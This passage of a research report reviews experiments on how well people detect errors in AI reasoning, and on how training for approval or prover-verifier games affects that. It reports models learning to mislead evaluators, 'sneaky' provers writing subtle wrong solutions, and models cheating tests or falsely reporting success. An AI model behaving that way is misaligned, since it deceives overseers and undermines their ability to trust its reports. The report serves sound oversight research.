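| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

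The paper gives the same overall test statistic, H(3) = 13.12, for all three outcomes. Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce the same value, so this looks like a copying error. The conclusions therefore rest on the separate tests comparing each interactive layout with plain text. The evidence is strongest for the graph, with p = 0.003 for verdicts and p < 0.001 for naming the faulty step. For the other two layouts, the p-values are between 0.02 and 0.05. None of the differences in time is significant.

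Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment barely measured false alarms. Whatever the false alarm rates were, students detected more of the wrong solutions with the graph (between 84% and 95%) than with plain text (between 71% and 82%).

Students who read the graph may also have objected to more of the correct solutions, but extra suspicion can't explain why they were so much better at naming the faulty step. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. Even if the graph had raised detection from 71% to 95% and students had guessed the step in every extra case, their score for naming the faulty step would have risen by only about 6 points, instead of the 19 it actually rose.

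It is less clear that the graph itself made the difference, because the three interactive layouts didn't differ significantly from one another. The features they shared may explain most of the improvement. A reader who can see the problem's numbers beside each step has less to remember, and in a study by Baum and colleagues, developers with better working memory found more of the scattered defects. The summary may also have helped by giving students correct values to check against. In ordinary use, a model that misread the problem might also write the summary and repeat its mistake there.

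Zhou and colleagues also compared the layouts within each of their nine types of error and found no significant difference for any of them. Each student saw only one example of each type, so the experiment was too small to show which errors a better display helps with.

### Different ways of writing the solution

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, changed the text instead of the display. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats:

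- Direct answer: the prompt didn't ask for any reasoning.
- Plain chain of thought: the prompt asked the model to think step by step.
- Self-consistency: the model wrote several chains and chose the answer that most of them reached.
- Plan-and-solve: the model wrote a plan and then carried it out.
- Least-to-most: the model split the problem into easier sub-questions.
- Buffer of thoughts: the model applied a general template for that kind of problem.

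The researchers planted one error in some of the solutions. They asked 50 students to name the faulty step or say there was no error, and later to choose the most helpful format overall.

| Format | Wrong solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Faulty step named correctly | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 (95%) | 11 |
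| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 0 |
| Plan-and-solve | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 (57%) | 13 |
| Least-to-most | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 11 |
| Buffer of thoughts | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 (52%) | 7 |

Detection rates were between 92% and 96% in every format, so the formats differed mainly in how often students could say where the error was. The scores for locating the error leave out students who noticed a problem but didn't name a step.

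Most formats have only 20 to 27 judgments behind each figure, so small differences mean little. The false alarm rate was 7.7% for plain chain of thought and 19.2% for plan-and-solve, but that is a difference of three judgments, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The gap in localization between the same two formats is more convincing. It would arise by chance less than 1% of the time by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. But this is one of many possible comparisons among six formats, and Lim and colleagues report no significance tests of their own.

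Comparisons with least-to-most and buffer of thoughts are less reliable. In the factual problems, the researchers planted errors only in those two formats, so the scores for those formats come from a different mix of errors.

The detection rates were probably high partly because each student judged a single problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. A student who had already read a correct version could notice that a later one gave a different number. Someone who gets only one solution from an AI can't make that comparison.

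Plan-and-solve may have scored poorly because a false assumption can appear both in the plan and in the steps that carry it out, while the answer key accepts only one step. Students also had trouble identifying the type of error. None of the 12 who named the right step in a plan-and-solve solution chose the right type, compared with 10 of 21 for plain chain of thought.

### Can both results be right?

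The results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how students saw and moved through it. Their graph displayed an ordinary step-by-step solution. Lim and colleagues changed the wording and organisation of the reasoning. Plain chain of thought could therefore be a good way to write a solution even if plain paragraphs are a poor way to display it.

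A format may help when it brings together what a reader has to compare, which would explain most of the results. The interactive layouts put the problem's numbers next to the steps that use them. A plan or a template gives the reader more text to match against the solution. Least-to-most also adds structure, but it gives each sub-question its own short answer, much as some reading techniques for software documents give a reader one narrow task at a time. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has tested both kinds of change in the same experiment.

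The two localization scores for plain text, 66% and 95%, can't be compared directly because Lim and colleagues used shorter solutions, averaging fewer than four steps, and showed each student the same problem repeatedly.

### Do people prefer the layouts that help them?

Plan-and-solve got the most votes for overall helpfulness, two more than plain chain of thought, but its readers were much worse at finding the faulty step. When asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 of the 50 students chose plan-and-solve and 4 chose plain chain of thought. Some students may have voted a format most helpful because it made them feel most sure.

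Students' answers to more specific questions matched their performance better. Sixteen students said plain chain of thought made it easiest to detect incorrect steps, and six chose plan-and-solve. For seeing where the reasoning went wrong, least-to-most got 13 votes, plain chain of thought 10 and plan-and-solve 5. Students also located errors best in the least-to-most and plain chain-of-thought formats.

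In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, students rated the graph highest for understanding solutions and identifying errors, and those who read it performed best. But they rated the program highest for engagement and stepwise text highest as a way to study maths in future. A developer who asked only about engagement or future study could have picked a different layout.

So preference sometimes agrees with error detection, but we have to measure detection to know whether it does. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, mention other cases where the two differed. Fernandes and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings without performing better. In another study, highlighting parts of a chain of thought helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones more persuasive. This could mean highlighting makes readers less willing to object without making them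 better at telling right from wrong.

### What happens with longer and harder reasoning?

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, with 12 people each, of how people check an AI agent that browses the web. In the first, participants used the agent's standard display, a long list of its actions with summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, and a participant believed it, although the agent had added only two.

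The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. People found the most errors with a summary called a specification, which they also liked best, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process, which they liked least.

The flowchart and Zhou and colleagues' graph contained different things, which may explain why the graph succeeded and the flowchart did poorly. The graph showed the values and operations behind a calculation, so readers could check each one. The flowchart gave an overview of the agent's process, which could look sensible even if the agent had misread a page. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process was "reasonable".

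For the third study, the researchers built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than without it. A company that measured only speed and confidence would have considered the interface a clear success. With only 12 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

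Current models write much longer reasoning than grade-school problems require. Conklin and North cite a collection of 1,260 reasoning traces with 247,700 steps, or nearly 200 per trace. Students in Zhou and colleagues' study took about a minute to check four to seven steps. At that pace, checking 200 steps would take more than half an hour, even if every step were as easy as school arithmetic.

Long traces are also harder to follow because models correct themselves or switch approach partway through. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a trace with errors. The users complained of length and repetition, and several couldn't connect conclusions to premises because of these corrections and switches. Some needed to look things up elsewhere to check a claim.

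Chen and colleagues built a tool that draws the links between steps and flags possible errors. Interviews with 16 users indicated that it helped them understand traces and identify faulty steps, but interviews can't provide a detection rate. The tool depends on a language model to identify which earlier steps each conclusion relies on. In the study that introduced this method, models found 90% of such links. If the diagram leaves out the link between line 3 and line 90, a reader who relies on it may be less likely to notice that the two lines conflict.

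Some users can't see the full reasoning. Conklin and North report that OpenAI provides only summaries through its own interface, while the interfaces for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 provide the reasoning text. A summary is quicker to read, but it may omit the step that contains the error.

Difficulty matters as well as length. An undergraduate can solve a grade-school problem and reject any solution with a different answer, whatever its layout. Few readers can check a research-level proof this way. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses AI-written proofs that two or three mathematicians had refereed. The researchers discarded one system's proofs because they had so many errors. Of the rest, they kept only those on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of the remaining 16 proofs were flawed, containing 24 errors in total. Newer models may make fewer mistakes,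 but a clearer layout wouldn't give an ordinary reader the mathematical knowledge needed to find them.

### Length, tone and references

When readers can't check every step, they may judge an answer by its appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics rate answers from four chatbots. The raters tended to favour long, formally structured answers with many references, even when the references were unreliable or irrelevant. On a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini's answer was 1,551 words long and LeChat's was 386, but the researchers found no matching gain in quality. The raters all belonged to the research team, and nobody varied an answer's length while keeping its content the same, so the study can't show how much any of these features matters.

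Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of length in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 people, most with professional experience of analysis or decision-making, to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning above it intact, so readers could catch the error by comparing the two.

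| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 28% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 20% |

With short answers, people rejected wrong conclusions no more often than right ones. They did best with medium-length answers, but this result is very uncertain. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so each figure for wrong answers depends on only two or three questions, which may have differed in ways unrelated to length. Even the longest answer had only 150 words. More strikingly, people often accepted a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning just above it.

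The evidence on tone is better because Park and colleagues assigned it at random. Some of their 800 readers saw explanations with phrases such as "without doubt", while others saw neutral or hedged wording. The odds that a reader would flag an error were about 39% lower with confident wording than with neutral wording. Confident wording didn't change how much readers said they trusted the system, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect. The analysis included explanations without errors, so confident wording may have made readers less willing to object rather than worse at spotting mistakes.

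Park and colleagues also found that people who reported more trust tended to flag fewer errors (r = −0.45). This is partly expected, since noticing an error is a good reason to trust a system less. But high trust may therefore come from overlooking errors. A model trained to win readers' approval could learn to do so by adjusting length, tone and references, which are easy to change, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

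## What happens to detection when a model is trained to convince its checker?

The share of errors people catch depends on which errors a model makes, and training changes those errors. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If the raters overlook an error, the answer gets a good rating and the training does nothing to discourage the error.

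Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and people notice 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, for an overall detection rate of 55%. If training removes the errors they notice, 5 obvious and 40 subtle ones remain. The same people, reading just as carefully, would catch only 28% of those.

The model in this example has still improved, because about 32 errors now get past its readers instead of 45. The outcome is worse if the model can't find the right answer and learns to make its errors less obvious instead. If all 100 errors become subtle, people will miss 80. In both cases, a detection rate measured before training overstates the share of remaining errors that people will catch.

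### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people caught errors by two small models, now long out of date, before and after such training. One model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on test cases of their own. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

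The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests available. The researchers chose this reward to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

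| Training | Change in share of outputs approved | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs detected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 59.0%, 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 53.3%, 29.8% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 70.4%, 52.1% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models gave hardly any more correct answers. The detection rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the drop in detection. An unsure evaluator counted as rejecting the output. After the task-specific training, people judged the answers less accurately than chance.

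Less effort doesn't explain the drop either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages from both the original and the trained model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

Training changed the kinds of errors the models made. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One program written after training failed about two thirds of the full set of tests but passed all three that the evaluators wrote. The original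 model's program for the same problem was less faulty, but evaluators could see from its clear structure that it had left out a condition.

Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct instead of convincing. These models became more accurate, and people's tendency to accept wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the reward for being convincing, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise.

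### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a side effect of ordinary training, and others cited it that way. For example, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, cites it as confirmation that RLHF can push a model into a persuasive but misleading style.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found two serious problems with the question-answering task. During training, the program cut every passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model chose the same letter,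 either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then trained a newer model on full passages and prompted it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly, though the choice of model or prompt mattered too.

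This replication covered only one of the three training setups, and no people judged the results, so we don't know whether evaluators would have caught more of the corrected model's errors. Chandna and colleagues also found that the code had cut off about 30% of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't retrain the programming model.

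The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that shortening texts is common in training software and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The original paper mentioned neither choice. Both sides accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

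The dispute does not change the finding that people caught far fewer errors once a model had been trained on a reward it could raise by sounding right. It is much less clear how often ordinary training has this effect. The corrected run suggests that a model will learn to answer correctly if it can, so training on approval may be most harmful on problems that are too hard for both the model and its raters. Nobody has tested this with people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a study of models trained to persuade, used language models in place of human readers.

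### Completeness and soundness

If a model can learn to exploit a fixed checker, one remedy is to train the checker as well. Computer scientists judge such a pairing by two properties, which come from the theory of interactive proofs:

- Completeness: the checker accepts right solutions.
- Soundness: the checker rejects every wrong solution, including those written to fool it.

Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against models of the same kind as the one that wrote the solution. Their definition of completeness also requires the model to solve the problem correctly. In practice, they look for approximate versions of both, since people and language models are imperfect checkers. Completeness then corresponds to a low false alarm rate. Soundness requires a high detection rate even for the most misleading errors a comparable model can produce, not just a high average.

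A few kinds of check are reliable however persuasive the writer is. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of multiplying two large matrices, or grids of numbers. To check an AI's answer, a person picks a random column of zeros and ones and multiplies it by the second matrix and then by the first. She then multiplies the same column by the AI's answer and compares the two results. This takes far less work than redoing the multiplication, and a wrong answer fails at least half the time. Five such checks, each with a new random column, would miss it at most once in 32 attempts. The AI can't change those odds with a better explanation, because they come from the random choice of column.

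The person can still make mistakes. If she does each check correctly 95% of the time and any mistake makes a right answer look wrong, a right answer will pass all five checks only 77% of the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove general limits of this kind, but they tested their method only with language models as checkers. Most written arguments have no such random check, so the only way to find out whether a reader can be fooled is to try to fool one.

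### How a prover-verifier game works

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built the attempt to fool the checker into the training. Their game has two players, a small language model called the verifier and a larger one called the prover. It uses grade-school maths problems with known answers and runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each.
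2. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems. For each one, a prompt assigns it a helpful or a sneaky role at random. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers train a fresh verifier on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, and the next round begins.

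Wrong solutions that the verifier accepted in one round were used to train the next verifier. Over the rounds, the prover needed more and more training to find such solutions.

Sneaky solutions also became subtler. One from the first round gives 45 + 90 as 110 and 3 × 60 as 150. A later one works out how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet, if a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three. Everything after that follows correctly. Progress was uneven, however, and another solution from the same round gives the number of days in November as 11.

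The method also depends on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier was trained with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a much smaller verifier, the prover produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

The researchers also tried a version without roles, which rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. This is closer to ordinary RLHF. They stopped each round once the prover got fewer than 20% of its answers right, which shows that a model trained only to convince a checker can end up giving mostly wrong answers. Retraining the verifier on these failures made it harder to fool, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions.

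### Did the solutions become easier for people to check?

In the main human test, the 75 contractors with 45 seconds per solution made 15,983 judgments. The researchers left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

The first model tested was trained only to get the right answer. As its training went on, contractors judged its solutions less accurately and took longer to do so. The model had started solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. So solutions can become hard to check even when a model isn't rewarded for misleading people.

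Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these were only about as easy to judge as the model's solutions had been before training, but many more of them were correct.

Contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call this test "potentially flawed". It was an earlier pilot with only ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice could therefore have made the measured fall smaller than the true one, while fatigue or boredom could have made it larger.

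This weak test is also the only one that bears on whether people can resist a model trained to deceive. The wrong solutions in the main test of the game came from the helpful prover, which was trained to be correct, so they were ordinary mistakes. The results are therefore better evidence about completeness and ordinary errors than about soundness. They do suggest that wrong solutions that fool a small model also tend to fool people in a hurry.

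The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long surpassed, on problems easy enough for contractors to solve themselves. The game also needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope a model trained on such problems would still write legible solutions to others, but they didn't test this.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was correct about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). A developer who wanted solutions that people could check would have had to accept about twice as many wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

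There is some evidence of a similar conflict in newer models. Roytburg and colleagues gave weak language models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 strong models, those that solved more problems tended to write reasoning that helped the weak ones less (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model's reasoning was the second least helpful. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, wrote the most helpful reasoning, so accurate models don't have to be hard to follow. The study had no human participants, and it tested whether the weak models could continue an argument, not whether they could notice an error in it.

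Part of the tax may arise because the same text is used both to solve the problem and to explain the solution. A model working on a problem may benefit from trying several approaches and using shorthand, while a reader wants only the steps that matter. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a second model to rewrite the solution, and Kim and Lee tried it. They first trained a solver to get right answers, then trained a translator to rewrite each solution, keeping the same answer, so that a small verifier could check it. As in the original game, the translator also had a sneaky role, in which it argued for wrong answers.

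| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The gap between the last two rows is probably larger than the real advantage of splitting the jobs, because the prover in the ordinary game had to write its final solution without any rough work. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have lowered its score. They also used small, old models.

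More importantly, Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so nobody knows whether people find them easier to check. The translator's texts became shorter and more structured, but the layout experiments showed that a tidy format doesn't always help readers find errors. The translator also has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was for 43% of the problems. A good translation of a wrong solution would make the faulty step easier to see, but a bad one could just make the argument for the wrong answer smoother. A human test would need to measure how often people catch the errors in those solutions.

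### Will errors in AI-written research be the ones reviewers miss?

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the concern about approval to a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that errors in this research will be harder to find than those in human research, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. They give five reasons, and the evidence for them varies.

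| Reason | What researchers have measured | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval leaves errors that reviewers miss | People caught fewer errors after such training, in small experiments with disputed or flawed designs | That it happens with research papers and expert reviewers |
| AI makes errors unlike human ones | Little that bears on detection | That reviewers find unfamiliar errors harder to spot |
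| AI-written papers share the same errors | AI reviewers sometimes all miss the same planted errors | How strongly errors in AI research are related |
| Reviewers have too much to read | Fast code reviewers find fewer defects, though this is a correlation | That AI will produce more than reviewers can handle |
| Some arguments will be beyond human understanding | Nothing yet for safety research | That showing an AI is safe will require such arguments |

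Bowkis and colleagues also cite evidence that models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. Neither figure measures how often people fail to notice, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Its example of an unfamiliar error is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to check file names. But their strangeness could also make such errors easier to notice. To find out, researchers would have to give the same reviewers human and AI papers with known errors and compare the detection rates.

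Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that its failure invalidates them all, that chance rises to one in ten. A reviewer could check each paper carefully and still badly underestimate the risk. Nobody has measured how close real AI research comes to the second case.

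One objection is that human researchers are also under pressure to convince reviewers. They learn which claims get published, and reviewers don't catch every error. In the BMJ experiments, medical reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors planted in papers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors, but expect the pressure on AI to be stronger. This is plausible because a model can receive thousands of ratings in one training run, far more than a scientist gets in a career. But stronger pressure doesn't by itself show that the resulting papers contain more undetected errors, and an AI may make fewer errors to begin with.

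The paper's remaining premise is that safety research can't rely on later work to expose mistakes the way other sciences often do, because a dangerous AI might already be in use by then. This makes a missed error more harmful but not more likely.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment to test part of their forecast. One team would tell an AI agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another would look for them with AI help. This would show which errors reviewers miss and how well different kinds of review work. But errors an agent is told to hide may differ from those that arise when a model is trained on reviewers' approval, so the experiment would also need papers from models trained that way.

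## What must an experiment show before an AI output counts as checkable by people?

AI output counts as checkable by people if an experiment shows that specified readers, within a specified time, reject wrong outputs and accept right ones at specified rates. The experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose would show which errors reviewers miss in AI-written research, but not whether people can check that research, because that also depends on who the reviewers are and how many misses are acceptable.

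The seven requirements below are this report's own proposal, not an established standard. Each follows from findings in earlier sections, but the researchers who made those findings haven't endorsed the list.

1. The experimenters name the readers, the time and tools they have, and the kind of output.
2. They report the detection rate and the false alarm rate together.
3. Readers have to name the faulty step.
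4. The outputs are as long as those in real use, and wrong about as often.
5. The wrong outputs include natural errors and errors chosen to escape notice, as well as planted ones.
6. The experimenters report results by type of error and state the worst.
7. Control groups see only the answer, or solve the problem themselves.

### Who reads, and under what conditions?

In the studies of short proofs, mathematicians rejected every clearly flawed argument, while first-year students rejected only about half of them. An experiment showing that people can check an output therefore applies only to readers who know about as much as its participants.

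The result also depends on the conditions under which people check. Kirchner and colleagues told their contractors not to use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and to guess if the 45 seconds ran out, while the students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs they judged. Instructions can also change the result. Harris and Perfetti's proofreaders found more misspellings when they were looking for errors than when they were reading mainly to understand. Someone who reads an AI's answer to learn something may therefore catch fewer errors than a participant whose only task is to find them.

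A complete claim might be: "Undergraduates who have passed a calculus course, working alone for two minutes without a calculator, reject 97% of this model's wrong solutions to school maths problems and accept 90% of its right ones." Nobody could repeat the test if the claim left out who the readers were or how long they had.

### Why do readers have to name the faulty step?

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, and measuring false alarms requires a fair number of correct outputs. If readers reject 10 of 100 correct outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is about 5% to 18%.

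Even with both rates, readers can reject a wrong output for a bad reason. Most of the students who rejected the flawed proof in Alcock and Weber's experiment did this. A student who rejects a proof because the notation looks odd may accept the same error in tidier notation. A wrong output should therefore count as caught only if the reader names the faulty step or another real error. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a study of automatic checkers for research claims, scores a checker's verdict separately from whether it found the planted fault, because a checker can reach the correct verdict while citing a different defect.

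A reader who picks one of six steps at random will be right one time in six, so naming the faulty step doesn't completely rule out guessing. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of AI judges on engineering problems, addresses this by showing each judge the step with a planted error and, separately, the same step without it. The judge gets credit only if it flags the faulty version and not the clean one. An experiment with people could give the two versions to different readers. Flags on the clean version would then show how often people object to that step when nothing is wrong with it.

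Some errors have no single location. If a solution leaves out a case, readers should be able to report the omission without choosing a line. When a plan-and-solve solution repeats a false assumption from its plan, the answer key should accept either location.

### How many errors do readers have to catch?

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, of which 200 are wrong, and readers mistakenly reject 10% of the right ones. They then accept 720 right solutions. To keep wrong solutions to at most 1% of those they accept, they can let through only about seven, so they must catch about 96.4% of the wrong solutions.

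The general formula comes from solving the residual error formula for the detection rate *s*, where *r* is the highest acceptable residual error rate, *q* the error prevalence and *f* the false alarm rate:

s = 1 − r(1 − q)(1 − f) / [q(1 − r)]

The required detection rate depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. The table assumes a false alarm rate of 10% and a residual error rate of 1%. Its last column shows how many wrong outputs readers would have to catch, without a miss, to demonstrate the required rate with 95% confidence.

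| Outputs that are wrong | Detection rate needed | Wrong outputs to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.7% | 16 |
| 10% | 91.8% | 36 |
| 20% | 96.4% | 81 |
| 50% | 99.1% | 329 |

If only 1% of outputs are wrong, the required detection rate is 10%, the same as the false alarm rate. Readers could achieve that by rejecting one output in ten at random, because the outputs already meet the target before anyone checks them.

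False alarms affect the required rate much less. Doubling the false alarm rate to 20% raises the required rate only from 96.4% to 96.8%. False alarms matter mainly because they lead readers to throw away good work or examine it again.

### How many wrong outputs does the experiment need?

If readers miss a share *m* of all wrong outputs, the chance that they catch every one of *n* independent wrong outputs is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A perfect score is good evidence against a miss rate of *m* only if readers with that miss rate would rarely achieve one. For 95% confidence, the chance has to be 5% or less, so the experiment needs at least this many wrong outputs:

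n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

To show a detection rate of at least 96.4%, which allows a miss rate of 3.64%, an experiment needs 81 wrong outputs, all caught. To show that readers miss less than 1%, it needs 299. The number needed is approximately 3 divided by *m*, where *m* is the highest miss rate allowed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same reasoning to work out how many AI drafts someone must audit, and find correct, before it is safe to stop checking them.

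A small experiment can make people seem much better at catching errors than they are. In the direct-answer format, the students in the study by Lim and colleagues flagged 25 of 26 wrong solutions, or 96.2%, almost exactly the rate needed in the example. But with so few verdicts, the true rate could be as low as 83%.

Good readers can also fail a small experiment. People who miss only 1% of errors would catch all 81 wrong outputs just 44% of the time. They are more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few misses. Readers can miss one of 129 wrong outputs, or two of 171, and still demonstrate a detection rate of at least 96.4%. Those with a 1% miss rate would pass the 171-output test about 75% of the time.

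### Why do repeated verdicts count for less?

The formula assumes that each test uses a different wrong output. Suppose a tenth of a model's wrong solutions contain an error that no reader notices, and everyone catches the errors in the rest, so the true miss rate is 10%. An experimenter picks ten wrong solutions and shows each to 30 people. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten contains such an error, in which case readers will catch the error in all 300 readings. If the verdicts were independent, that would show a miss rate below 1%. But the experiment tested only ten solutions, and ten perfect results can't rule out a miss rate of 25%.

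The 26 verdicts on direct answers have this weakness. They cover at most six texts, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in that format for only six problems. Different texts can also contain the same error, so 81 solutions that all confuse a circle's radius with its diameter are closer to one test than to 81.

The same applies to readers. Someone who catches 81 errors out of 81 is clearly a good checker, but her colleagues may not be. Lijo simulated a study in which 16 workers each did 15 tasks and the effect varied by worker. When the analysis treated all the tasks as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

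A simple solution is to give each reader a few texts that no one else reads. If 20% of outputs are wrong and 81 people read five each, they would read about 81 wrong outputs and 324 right ones, enough to estimate both rates.

### How closely should the test resemble real work?

How rare errors are and where they appear can affect how often people catch them, so a detection rate measured on short solutions that are mostly wrong may not hold for long ones that are mostly right.

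Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that showing students nine wrong solutions for every right one is unbalanced. They wanted each student to see all nine types of error, and they feared that adding nine right solutions would tire people. But they could have spread the types across students, showing each student about two wrong solutions and eight right ones. The 125 students would still have given about 250 verdicts on wrong solutions, and the researchers had 450 different wrong solutions to choose from.

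If a model is rarely wrong, a test that keeps its real error rate needs many outputs. Finding 81 wrong outputs takes about 405 outputs when 20% are wrong, but 8,100 when 1% are. To reduce that number, researchers could include more errors than usual in the main test and run a smaller test that varies only how often errors occur. If people catch a noticeably smaller share of errors when errors are rare, the main test overstates how well people would catch them in real use.

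The readers in an experiment should also know as much about the model's reliability as its users would. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the error rate in its drafts was 3%, when 30% of them contained a wrong figure. The reviewer could look up company figures, but it looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the final briefs still contained wrong figures. When it was told the true rate, none did. People may not behave the same way, but if they do, an experiment that warns readers to expect many errors will overstate how well people check a model they trust.

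### Are planted errors easier to find than natural ones?

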